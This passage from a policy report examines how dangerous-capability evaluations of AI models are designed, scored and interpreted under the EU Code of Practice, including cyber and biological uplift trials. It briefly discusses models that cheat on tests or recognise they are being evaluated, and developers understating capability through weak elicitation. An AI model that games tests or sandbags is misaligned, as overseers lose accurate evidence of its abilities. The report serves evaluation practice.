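The team also estimated coverage of the four risks, using its own judgement about which capabilities and propensities contribute to each. Its estimates were 88.2% for harmful manipulation, 1.7% for CBRN, 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of control. The manipulation figure is misleading because most of the questions it covers are about hallucination and social bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, tested the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. The team also added up labels to get these figures, and one question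 can have several labels, so the figures probably count some questions more than once.

The study has other limits. Its list of 13 capabilities and 9 propensities is slightly shorter than the final Code's, and some totals differ between tables. More importantly, the six benchmarks don't include the specialised SecureBio tests, although the team's survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic use them. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also commission confidential tests. Their results are good evidence that a company can't use popular public benchmarks alone to show compliance, but they don't show that companies leave these dangers untested.

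A year later, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tried to assemble better public evidence in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. The team includes Zhijing Jin, a member of the scientific panel. They sorted 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks under the Code's four risks and ran them on 18 models. They tested each request as published, reworded, and placed in a realistic work setting with invented documents and instructions. They left the original wording out of the final scores because models may have seen it in training.

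Anyone can inspect the results and choose between a model's average score and its worst score on each item. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B both average about 72 out of 100, where higher is safer, but their worst-case scores are 36 and 50. Across all 18 models, worst-case scores are between 14 and 37 points lower than average scores.

The pipeline partly closes the gap in coverage by including dedicated items for CBRN and cyber offence, but it does much less to supply the missing capability tests. Most of its scored benchmarks measure whether a model will help with a request or which views its answers favour. One cyber benchmark, for example, gives the model criminal tasks without the tools to carry them out, and records only whether it agrees to do them. The score for loss of control rests on a single set of multiple-choice questions about the model's preferences for things such as power or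 survival, and the answers reveal little about whether it could evade oversight or copy itself. The one benchmark of hazardous CBRN knowledge does not count towards the score.

Users can add capability to the score with a slider, which applies the formula

score = s<sup>1−w</sup> × (100 − c)<sup>w</sup>

Here *s* is the model's safety score, *c* is its result on a general intelligence index and *w* is the weight the user gives to capability, from 0 to 1. A model with *s* = 80 and *c* = 50 gets a combined score of 80 when *w* = 0, about 63 when *w* = 0.5 and 50 when *w* = 1. Because *c* measures general ability, it doesn't show whether a model is unusually good at cyber-attacks or at biology.

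This makes the index a poor basis for the Code's tiers, which companies must define by capabilities. A very capable model that usually refuses will score better than a weak model that agrees to everything, even if someone could remove the capable model's refusals. Emmerson and colleagues warn that the index is not a complete measure of systemic risk or legal compliance. Only 10 of the 21 users they surveyed reported understanding what the score does not represent.

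### Who should set the line

Supporters of thresholds want them set before companies face the pressure of a release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much they will accept. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomes the Code's tiers because companies must commit to them in advance instead of using their discretion around the time of release.

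These arguments support deciding early, which a company can do by itself. The main reason for the regulator to set a common threshold is that a company choosing its own has an incentive to set it high. The company can also revise its framework later, although the Code requires it to explain the change and notify the AI Office. A common threshold would make companies' claims comparable and prevent the least cautious company from gaining an advantage.

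Opponents reply that the science is too young. Martino Lena calls it "overly optimistic" to ask regulators for fixed safety standards when the technology is moving so fast. The Act's computing threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations is an example of the problem. The Code's chairs wrote the chapter on the assumption that it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, but they warn, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the chapter, that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years. They want the Commission to update the threshold and to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years.

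A fixed score would also encourage companies to game the test. Prandi and colleagues describe how test questions leak into training data and inflate models' results. On a dangerous-capability test, though, a company would want a low score, which it could get through weak elicitation. A company could do the same with a private threshold, but if the threshold were public, every company would know exactly which score to stay under.

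Both objections are much stronger against a fixed score than against a shared threat model. The AI Office could ask every provider to report how much its model would help the same five criminals attack the same kind of hospital network, and let the tests change as methods improve. There are few enough providers for its staff to compare the answers individually. Companies could also use a common format. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is drawn mainly from the Code, offers a starting point.

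Martino Lena proposes a different compromise for the next revision of the Code. The AI Office would maintain a public list of the points at which companies have to make value judgements, from identifying a model's risks to monitoring it after release. Each provider would have to disclose what it decided at each point and the principles behind the decision, but the AI Office would not tell providers what to decide. The Office could then see which companies make similar choices and which consistently differ from the rest.

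In the hospital example, every company would have to disclose how it counted refusals, and one that scored them as failures would stand out. That would be better than reading several long reports that each describe refusals differently or leave them out. But if all the companies made the same lenient choice, none would stand out, and the AI Office would still need its own view of how much help to the criminals is too much.

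## Designing a test whose result can be trusted

In the hospital example, the company acts if its model takes over the simulated network in at least 6 of 20 attempts. This rule is unreliable if a bug in the simulation blocks attacks that should work, if the model lacks a tool that real criminals would give it, or if 20 attempts are too few to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. Tests for biological and manipulation risks can fail in the same ways, so much of the guidance on good testing applies to all three types of risk.

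### Who has to follow which guidance

Appendix 3 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, comes closest to a rule for designing trustworthy tests. It requires tests to have internal validity, which means that the result comes from the model's behaviour and not from a fault in the test. Tests must also have external validity, which means that the result would hold outside the test, and be reproducible, which means that other people could repeat the test and get much the same result.

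Three other texts give more practical advice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public AI institutes from nine countries and the EU. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents NIST AI 800-2, a draft from NIST, the US government's standards agency. *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) comes from RAND, a non-profit research organisation.

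| Text | Written for | Tests it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice, Appendix 3 (July 2025) | Providers of GPAI models with systemic risk | All evaluations in a full risk assessment | A commitment for companies that signed the chapter |
| Network's document (July 2026) | Third-party evaluators | Automated tests that already exist | Voluntary |
| NIST AI 800-2 (January 2026) | Technical staff at AI developers, companies that use AI, and third-party evaluators | Automated benchmarks | Voluntary, published as a draft for comment |
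| RAND's suggestions (May 2025) | Providers, third-party evaluators, policymakers and academics | Uplift studies, benchmarks, and practices common to many tests | Suggestions |

Companies that signed the chapter must follow Appendix 3 in the full assessment before a release, but not in the lighter tests they run at intervals during development. Signing is optional, and following the *Code of Practice* (2025) does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. Nobody has to follow the other three texts. The AI Office might use them to judge what counts as state of the art, especially since the EU belongs to the network, but it doesn't have to.

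Appendix 3 is specific about resources but says little about procedure. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests, and it expects testers to combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger, shown for example by a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field. The network describes procedures in detail but sets no minimum time or qualifications, and it does not say what an evaluator with little money should do first. It also does not cover how to interpret results, while a third of NIST's draft is about analysis and reporting. RAND covers design, implementation, execution and documentation, and aims at the same three qualities as Appendix 3. An evaluator working under the Code could take the aims from Appendix 3 and most of the methods from the other texts.

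The network's document is the most detailed international guidance, but it leaves out the hardest tests. It excludes red-teaming and other safeguard tests, uplift studies, propensity tests and specialists' assessments of a model's work. It also excludes tests of agents, meaning models that use tools over many steps to complete a task, although many of its practices apply to them. Uplift studies matter most for biological risks and agent tests for cyber risks. The network plans to pay particular attention to agents next, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). For uplift studies, the network refers evaluators to RAND. A later paper by RAND researchers, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), draws on interviews with 16 people who run such studies and collects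 their solutions to common problems, such as shared libraries of tasks.

### Choosing what to measure

An evaluator should start with the decision that the test will inform. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three claims a test might support: that a model can do something, that it does so better than another model, or that its safeguards can withstand a certain attack. Each claim needs a different test. France's AI evaluation institute, in a paper summarised by UK AISI, advises evaluators to ask which results would change the next step. If a company would restrict its model whatever the score, it can probably spend its testing budget better elsewhere.

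The evaluator then defines the "construct", the exact ability that the test should measure. For the five criminals, this is the ability to take over an unfamiliar network without human help. A model could pass a multiple-choice quiz on network security and still fail at the attack. Such a quiz would be easy to run and mark, but it would have poor construct validity, meaning that it would not measure the ability it was meant to measure. Appendix 3 doesn't list construct validity separately, but a test that lacks it is unlikely to have external validity either.

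Such mistakes are common. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) cites a close analysis of four benchmarks for social bias, all of which had severe weaknesses in how they defined what they measured. The network warns that automatic marking makes the problem worse, because it encourages evaluators to test whatever a computer can easily score. It advises them to define precisely what they are measuring, state what that definition leaves out, and explain how each task relates to it.

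Some of this checking can happen before anyone runs the test. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* requires anyone who submits a new test for Inspect, AISI's testing software, to include a report on whether the test's name is accurate and its data and scoring are valid. Evaluators could also give the test to network specialists and to beginners. If the specialists did no better, the test would probably be measuring something other than skill at attacking networks.

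### Broken, leaked and outgrown tasks

A sound definition doesn't help if the tasks are faulty. In SWE-bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, models change real software projects and automatic checks test the result. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit from July 2026, estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. The public part has 731 tasks, according to NeuronFeed, so about 219 of them would be broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes tasks that were too strict, too vague or misleading. An overly strict check might reject a correct program because its solution differs from the original programmers'.

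Suppose that no model can pass the broken tasks. A perfect model would then score 70%, and a model that could solve half of the working tasks would score 35%. If the company had promised stronger safeguards at 40%, it would not add them for the second model, even though that model's true score was 50%. Broken tasks also shrink the gaps between models, since true scores of 90% and 60% would appear as 63% and 42%. Faults can also inflate scores if a check accepts wrong answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

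OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro five months earlier. Thousands of programmers could inspect its tasks, but few people see a confidential test on biological weapons, so faults in such a test could easily go unnoticed for longer. To find them, evaluators can have a specialist solve a sample of the tasks, check that the scoring accepts several correct answers, and examine any task that every model fails.

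A model may also have seen a task during training, which is called contamination. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro because its predecessor had this problem, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four checks for contamination:

- search the training data for passages that closely match the test;
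- use statistical methods to estimate whether each task was in the training data;
- put a unique random string in the test and see whether a model can complete it;
- use tasks that people wrote after the model's training ended.

Usually only the developer can do the first check, because it holds the training data. Writing new tasks avoids relying on the developer but costs more. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends treating a negative result from any of these detectors as weak evidence, and checking each model separately, because a test that is new to one model can be in another's training data. The surest protection is to keep the tasks secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a new American programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen, starting with models that handle both images and text.

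Contamination normally makes a model look more capable than it is. But in a dangerous-capability test, a memorised answer about a pathogen still matters, because a malicious user can get it from the model. The high score is a misleading guide to how the model would do on other questions, but it does show that the model can answer this one. An evaluator who simply deleted the contaminated questions could therefore remove a real hazard from the results.

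Tests also become outdated. A test is saturated when the best models all score too high to be told apart. If three models in a row score 97% on a set of laboratory questions, the evaluator can't tell from the scores whether the latest is more dangerous than the first. If a test is too hard, every model scores zero until one suddenly scores higher. The network recommends checking a test's range of difficulty in advance and, where its purpose calls for it, comparing models with people. A score of 10% might be alarming if specialists average 12%, but unremarkable if beginners average 60%. Such comparisons are only as good as the human data, and Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers need to collect and report those data far more rigorously.

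### Writing the protocol before seeing the results

A test's protocol sets out its tasks, instructions, tools, number of runs and scoring rules. In the hospital example, it would specify whether a refusal counts as a failure. That choice changed the model's success rate from 15% to 40%, so a company that makes it after seeing the results can pick the success rate it prefers.

Carro and colleagues, two of whom work at the AI Office, propose that evaluators "pre-register" their plans, as medical researchers do before a drug trial. Evaluators would record their goals, test design and planned analysis in advance, then report and justify any changes. The proposal responds to companies' incentive to report only the tests that make their models look good. For example, a company could run five dangerous-capability tests, find one alarming result and publish the other four. Pre-registration would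 expose the omission, provided the company registers every test and somebody compares the plan with the report.

The protocol also has to balance three aims, which the network names following NIST's draft: results should be comparable across models, conditions should resemble real use, and the cost should be reasonable. The first two often conflict, because conditions that suit one model may not suit another. They conflict most when the evaluator wants to measure a model's maximum capability.

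### Bringing out the model's full ability

Elicitation is itself an experiment. The evaluator changes one part of the set-up, looks at the effect and tries again. The evaluator can change many parts, and each has its own signs that the evaluator has not done enough.

| What the evaluator changes | Sign of too little elicitation |
|---|---|
| Wording of the instructions | The model misreads the task, or small changes in wording move the score a lot |
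| Reasoning effort, number of attempts and computing budget | The score still rises when the budget does |
| Tools and "harness" (the software that lets the model act and keep track of its work) | The model forgets earlier steps or stops after a tool fails |
| Safeguards | The model refuses tasks that it might be able to do |
| Further training on similar tasks | A small amount of training raises the score sharply |
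| The service that runs the model | The score is far below the developer's own published result |

The limit on how much text a model may process can by itself change a test's conclusion. OpenAI describes an AISI test of network attacks in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%. Testing only at the lower limit would have understated the model's ability, and even the higher limit did not establish a maximum, because performance was still rising.

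Appendix 3 requires a company to at least match the elicitation skills of the people in its threat model and the tools that the AI model will have in normal use. The minimum therefore depends on the scenario. The five criminals might buy a better harness but are unlikely to retrain a model, while a government agency could do both. The appendix also entitles testers to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate, and to enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower the score.

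It does not say when to stop. An evaluator could reasonably stop when several further improvements have made no difference, or when the effort exceeds anything the people in the threat model could manage. If the deadline comes first, the evaluator should report the score as a lower bound, as OpenAI also recommends. A company then can't treat the score as the model's limit, and needs a larger safety margin.

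Too much tuning can also mislead. Suppose a model's true success rate is 15%, and an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts on the same 20 tasks. If the outcomes are independent, there is about a 75% chance that at least one prompt will reach the trigger of 6 successes by luck. To prevent this, the network recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets: two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning the set-up, and the remaining 20–30% for the final result only.

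If specialists have written only 100 tasks on a hazardous subject, that division leaves 20 to 30 for the final score, which creates a lot of statistical uncertainty. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tasks matters more. An evaluator with few tasks might do better to tune on harmless tasks that need similar skills and save the hazardous ones for the final score.

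Testing models for their maximum ability also conflicts with testing them all under identical conditions. Suppose model A works best with short instructions and model B with long ones. With the same short instructions, A succeeds in 40% of tasks and B in 20%. With the best instructions for each, both succeed in 40%. The first comparison uses equal conditions, but a regulator who relied on it would think B was half as dangerous as A.

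The network recommends keeping the scoring identical at all times, while how far the instructions and settings may differ depends on the purpose of the test. OpenAI similarly considers fixed conditions right for measuring progress across models, as in METR's estimates of how long a task AI agents can complete, but says they can understate what one model can do. Following this advice would tend to raise dangerous-capability scores, including those of OpenAI's own models, so the company's interest in the matter is less reason than usual to doubt it.

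Regulators need results that can be compared across models and results that show each model's best performance. A company that wants to treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code has to compare two models on the same benchmarks, while a company deciding whether a model has reached a risk tier needs to know the best that model can do. Evaluators could run every model once in a common set-up and again after serious elicitation, and report the two results separately. They could also give each model the same working hours and computing budget for elicitation, and let the settings differ.

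### Running the test and checking the marks

The network advises evaluators to begin with small trial runs and fix any problems before running the full test. They should keep complete records of what the model received and did, as well as the model version, the settings and the version of the test code. An average score doesn't show why a model failed. It might fail ten tasks because it lacks the skill or because it put its answers in the wrong format, and only someone who reads the records can tell which.

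Reading failed runs is the easiest way to find such errors, and it also helps catch models that cheat or recognise that they are being tested. When there are too many records to read, evaluators can search them for typical refusal phrases or have another model scan them, then check a sample by hand. Inspect Evals requires evaluators to analyse the records for each model but allows a random sample of 100 for larger tests.

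Grading introduces errors of its own. A computer can check whether a program runs, but not easily whether a long answer about laboratory work is correct, so evaluators often use a language model as the grader. Even a fairly accurate grader can badly distort the result when successes are rare. Suppose that the tested model gives a correct answer 2% of the time, and that the grader accepts 90% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 5% of incorrect ones. It will accept

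0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7%

of all answers, more than three times the true rate, and most of the "successes" will be mistakes.

Experts can check the automatic grader by marking a representative sample of the same answers. If the grader accepts 12% of 1,000 answers, and in a random sample of 100 it accepts 12 and the experts accept 8, then it overcounts by about 4 percentage points and the corrected rate is about 8%. Statisticians call a general form of this method prediction-powered inference. The network suggests it, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also recommends combining automatic marks with a small set of human ones. The uncertainty in the correction depends mainly on how many answers the experts mark. The markers have to be experts because a layperson, like the grader, may be too ready to accept answers that sound confident.

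### How much a count of successes can prove

Suppose that the model fails to take over the network in all of its first 10 attempts. It would be wrong to conclude that it can't do it. If its true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, it will fail *n* times in a row with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that the failures leave plausible at the usual 95% level of confidence:

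p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

| Runs, all of them failures | Success rate that is still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | up to about 26% |
| 29 | up to about 10% |
| 59 | up to about 5% |
| 299 | up to about 1% |

For larger numbers of runs, 3 divided by *n* gives nearly the same answer. Whether a 1% success rate is low enough depends on how many attempts the criminals can afford, so OpenAI suggests also reporting the expected cost of a success. At 1% and €20 an attempt, a success would cost €2,000 on average, which a ransom gang could easily afford.

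When there are some successes, the evaluator needs a range with two ends. The probability of exactly *k* successes in *n* independent runs is

C(n, k) × p<sup>k</sup> × (1 − p)<sup>n−k</sup>

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* runs succeed. The exact binomial interval contains every true rate under which the observed count would not be surprisingly high or low. For 3 successes in 20 runs, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 38%. At 3%, a result of three or more would be rare, and at 38% so would a result of three or fewer. The company observed 15%, comfortably below its trigger of 30%, but the data don't rule out a true rate above the trigger. With 30 successes in 200 independent runs, the observed rate would be the same and the interval would shrink to about 10–21%.

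The word "independent" matters here. Suppose that the 200 runs consist of 10 attempts at each of 20 tasks. If the model always solves three of the tasks and never solves the others, the repeat attempts add almost nothing, and the evaluator has learned about 20 tasks, not 200. Survey statisticians estimate the loss by dividing the number of runs by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of runs per task and ρ measures how alike the runs on one task are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With *m* = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so 200 runs carry about as much information as 36 independent ones. The interval around 15% widens to roughly 5–31% and includes the trigger again. For the same reason, 299 failures on a single simulated network say little about hospitals with different networks. Once repeat runs agree closely, money is better spent on new tasks.

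In a separate report, NIST AI 800-3, NIST recommends a more flexible tool called generalized linear mixed models. These statistical models estimate how hard each task is and how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between tasks. NIST tried them on 22 language models and three benchmarks and found that in many cases they measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The report also distinguishes a language model's accuracy on the tasks in the test from its accuracy on the wider range of tasks they represent. Executive Gov reports that the two can differ and need different calculations. Accuracy on the wider range is usually the relevant figure for a question about real attacks.

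An evaluator should also work out the test's statistical power, the chance that it will detect a real danger. If the model's true success rate is exactly 30%, it has only a 58% chance of reaching 6 successes in 20 runs, so the company would miss the danger about four times in ten. Lowering the trigger to 4 successes raises the chance of detection to 89%, but a model with a true rate of 10% would then reach the trigger 13% of the time, compared with 1% before. More runs reduce both errors, as long as the trigger is set between the rate the company can tolerate and the rate it wants to catch.

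Power is a bigger constraint on uplift studies, because the researchers have to recruit people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups with success rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.85 × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

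participants. If 10% of people succeed without the model and 20% with it, that comes to almost 200 people per group. A study with 20 people in each group would probably find no significant difference even though the model had doubled the success rate. "No significant uplift" is only reassuring if the report also gives the smallest effect that the study could have detected.

### Reporting the result so that others can check it

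The members of the network had agreed on some rules for reports before they wrote their guidance. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists them: evaluators should describe each test separately, include estimates of uncertainty, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. In a useful summary of the hospital test, the evaluator would report that the model took over the network in 3 of 20 attempts (15%, with a 95% interval of 3–38%), that 5 refusals were counted as failures, and that the success rate was still rising when the budget ran out. Reporting only that the model scored below the evaluator's threshold would be accurate but would omit these details, which a regulator needs.

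Reproducibility is harder to achieve, even for public tests. Carro and colleagues cite a review in which 17 of 24 benchmarks lacked easy-to-run scripts for repeating the published results. For dangerous capabilities, publishing the tasks would make them unreliable for testing future models and might help an attacker. According to UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute argues for openness about aims and methods but would withhold sensitive details such as biological or cyber datasets. Appendix 3 requires reproducibility, with no exception for hazardous tests, but it doesn't require that the public be able to repeat them. A company could meet the requirement by letting a second team, bound by confidentiality, rerun the test from the written protocol. If the two scores were very different, the AI Office would learn more from the disagreement than from either score alone.

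## Testing for biological and chemical weapons capability

Biological tests range from quizzes that a computer can mark in minutes to laboratory trials that last for weeks. Making a biological weapon takes knowledge, practical skill and the judgement to work out why an experiment failed. The quick tests mostly measure knowledge, and the main dispute in the field is how far knowledge alone would get someone. The trials described below are all biological. Anthropic's thresholds also cover chemical weapons, about which there seems to be much less public evidence.

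| Method | What a result can show | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written knowledge questions | Whether the model knows the facts | Whether anyone could use them | $2.9 million to build one set, LAB-Bench |
| Troubleshooting questions | Whether the model diagnoses failed experiments as well as specialists do | Whether a novice would know what to ask | About $0.4 million to build one set |
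| Agent tasks | Whether the model can plan an experiment or run equipment | Whether a person could carry out the plan | Specialists' time to write and check tasks |
| Expert red-teaming | What a specialist can get out of the model | How much that adds to a web search | Specialists' time |
| Trial on paper | How much the model improves people's answers | Whether those people could do the work | Participants' time, up to 13 hours for one task |
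| Laboratory trial | How much the model improves people's work | What other people, or newer models, could do | $1.9 million for the largest |

The dollar figures come from a researcher who helped run the laboratory trial and wrote about it for METR (2026). The set of questions cost more than the eight-week experiment, but a company can rerun the questions cheaply on every new model. However, the researcher points out that models now beat most such tests within months, which makes the yearly costs more similar.

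### Questions and tasks on a screen

A low score on a knowledge test used to be reassuring, because a model that knew less than a specialist could hardly replace one. Models now outperform experts on most of the biology benchmarks, so these tests can no longer rule out danger. They have never been able to confirm it either, because a high score doesn't prove that a model can replace a specialist.

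Troubleshooting questions are closer to laboratory work. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about problems in virology experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts took portions of it and averaged 22%, while the latest models score between 55% and 61%. The test can still rank models, since none is near 100%, but it is saturated as a comparison with individual experts. The questions use specialists' vocabulary and include the relevant details, whereas a novice with a failed experiment might not know which details matter.

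Agent tasks are harder for current models. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of planning routine DNA work, GPT-6 Astra passed 27.0% of the protocol-writing tasks. With ten attempts at each, it solved 36 of the 50 at least once. Most of its failed plans were nearly right, with errors that an experienced biologist would catch by checking, and the failures rarely came from missing basic knowledge. A specialist could therefore get much more from ten plans than a novice, who might not be able to pick out a good one.

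*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a different test from LAB-Bench, took 20 real decisions from laboratory records and asked agents what to do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge but did not apply it. The figures are rough because there were only 20 tasks, each run once, and the interval for Astra runs from 34% to 48%. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced another 100 tasks in November 2026. The tasks use raw experimental data because the tidy charts in published papers may hide how ambiguous everyday results are.

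None of these tests involves laboratory work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) went further with one task, in which a model writes instructions for a liquid-handling robot. The researchers tried this task in a laboratory with a harmless commercial kit. The model had help from a person, who photographed the robot's equipment and told the model where the materials were.

### Red teams and trials on paper

In expert red-teaming, a specialist questions the model as an attacker might and judges whether the answers are dangerous. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report, describes scientists who did this for AI companies. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said one chatbot answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". Red-teaming doesn't saturate as a benchmark does, because specialists can keep changing their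 questions.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. The point about public information is weaker than it sounds. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer, for *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, that getting everything in one answer is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing. But red-teaming can't measure that difference, because it has no comparison group attempting the same task without the model.

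A trial without lab work does include that second group. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Four of the study's eight task sets had scores from experts who had only the internet, and the novices with models beat those experts on three of the four.

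The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 28%, about half the score of the latest models alone, although the novices may have used older models. Either the novices asked poor questions or they failed to recognise good answers. A trial therefore measures a model and its users together, so the same model could look more dangerous once people had learned to use it well.

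### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether this help carries over to the laboratory. The team at Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks' relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

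An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of the participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block hazardous requests. The other 76 used the internet with all known AI tools blocked. Everyone had four hours of training in using models before learning which group they were in.

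The five tasks were to measure liquids accurately, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Before the trial began, the team registered completion of all three core tasks (growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus) as its primary endpoint, the result on which it would judge the trial.

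Only 4 of the 77 people with access to AI models did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the trial found no significant difference.

The models seemed to help more with the individual tasks. People who had them did better on four of the five, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without them. That difference was not quite statistically significant. It was significant among participants who attended nearly every session, but the team did not correct for comparing several tasks, so this result is only suggestive.

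Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that models helped at all was about 86%. People with models also led at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, but the steps are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones.

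Participants did not find the models especially useful. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and the people with access to models had a lower opinion of them by the end. About 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Those who used the models most were no more successful at growing cells.

### What the null result supports

Hong and colleagues expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, a gap that about 75 people per group would be enough to detect. The observed rates were much lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

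The formula for the size of an uplift study shows what a larger trial would need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, each group needs

7.85 × [0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868] / (0.132 − 0.066)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 318

people, or about 320. That is four times the size of the groups in the trial. A test that looks only for improvement, as theirs did, would need about 250. Larger effects are much easier to detect:

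| Effect of the model, starting from 6.6% | Success rate with the model | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Success doubles | 13.2% | About 320 |
| Success rises by 15 percentage points | 21.6% | About 80 |
| Success rises fivefold | 33% | About 30 |

The trial is good evidence against a very large effect. If 4 people in 77 succeed, the true success rate for similar people with the same models is unlikely to be above about 13%. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27%, so they had good reason to lower their estimates of the risk from those models.

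The trial's results are compatible with a doubling, so they do not show that models had no effect. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could change the main result. Two more successes would have put the group with models ahead. The trial also does not show what trained biologists could do, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case. It provides little evidence about today's models, which are more than a year newer than those tested. By late November 2026, nobody appeared to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models.

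### Whether hands-on skill is the bottleneck

Test scores may overstate the risk, because most people are stopped by a lack of practical skill. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera calculates that a plan with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of working, has less than a 1% chance of succeeding. Help with one step hardly changes that. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, covered in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found something similar in ordinary science. Researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

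If models instead help a little with every step, raising each chance of success from 50% to 70%, the whole plan's chance of success rises about tenfold, to 8%. So the disagreement is partly about whether models help only with planning or throughout the work, and the 2025 trial was too small to show which.

Others think that trials are too small and too late to reassure anyone. They gained some support in November 2026 from *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND. The researchers looked at the DNA task, which began with choosing the right pieces of DNA, a step people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with access to models as having chosen correctly, but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the lab work.

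According to the participants' notebooks, many had ordered the right pieces along with wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had both the right pieces and a method that could work, so the success rate in the lab could be as high as 12 in 29, or 41%, compared with 21% on the original count. The models had often given bad advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

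This weakens the claim that hands-on skill explains the null result. It doesn't show that new models would produce a large uplift, because the people who chose wrongly might also have failed at the laboratory work. The 41% figure comes from a group that had already solved one difficult problem, and its members may also have been better at laboratory work.

Hands-on laboratory work may also become less of an obstacle. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory. Few attackers have a robotic laboratory, but some companies rent them out, so it would be unwise to assume that the need to do experiments by hand will always limit attackers.

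On balance, the trial justifies less alarm about novices using mid-2025 models than the models' test scores suggested. It provides only weak evidence about novices using current models and almost no evidence about people who already have laboratory skills.

### What Anthropic's judgements rest on

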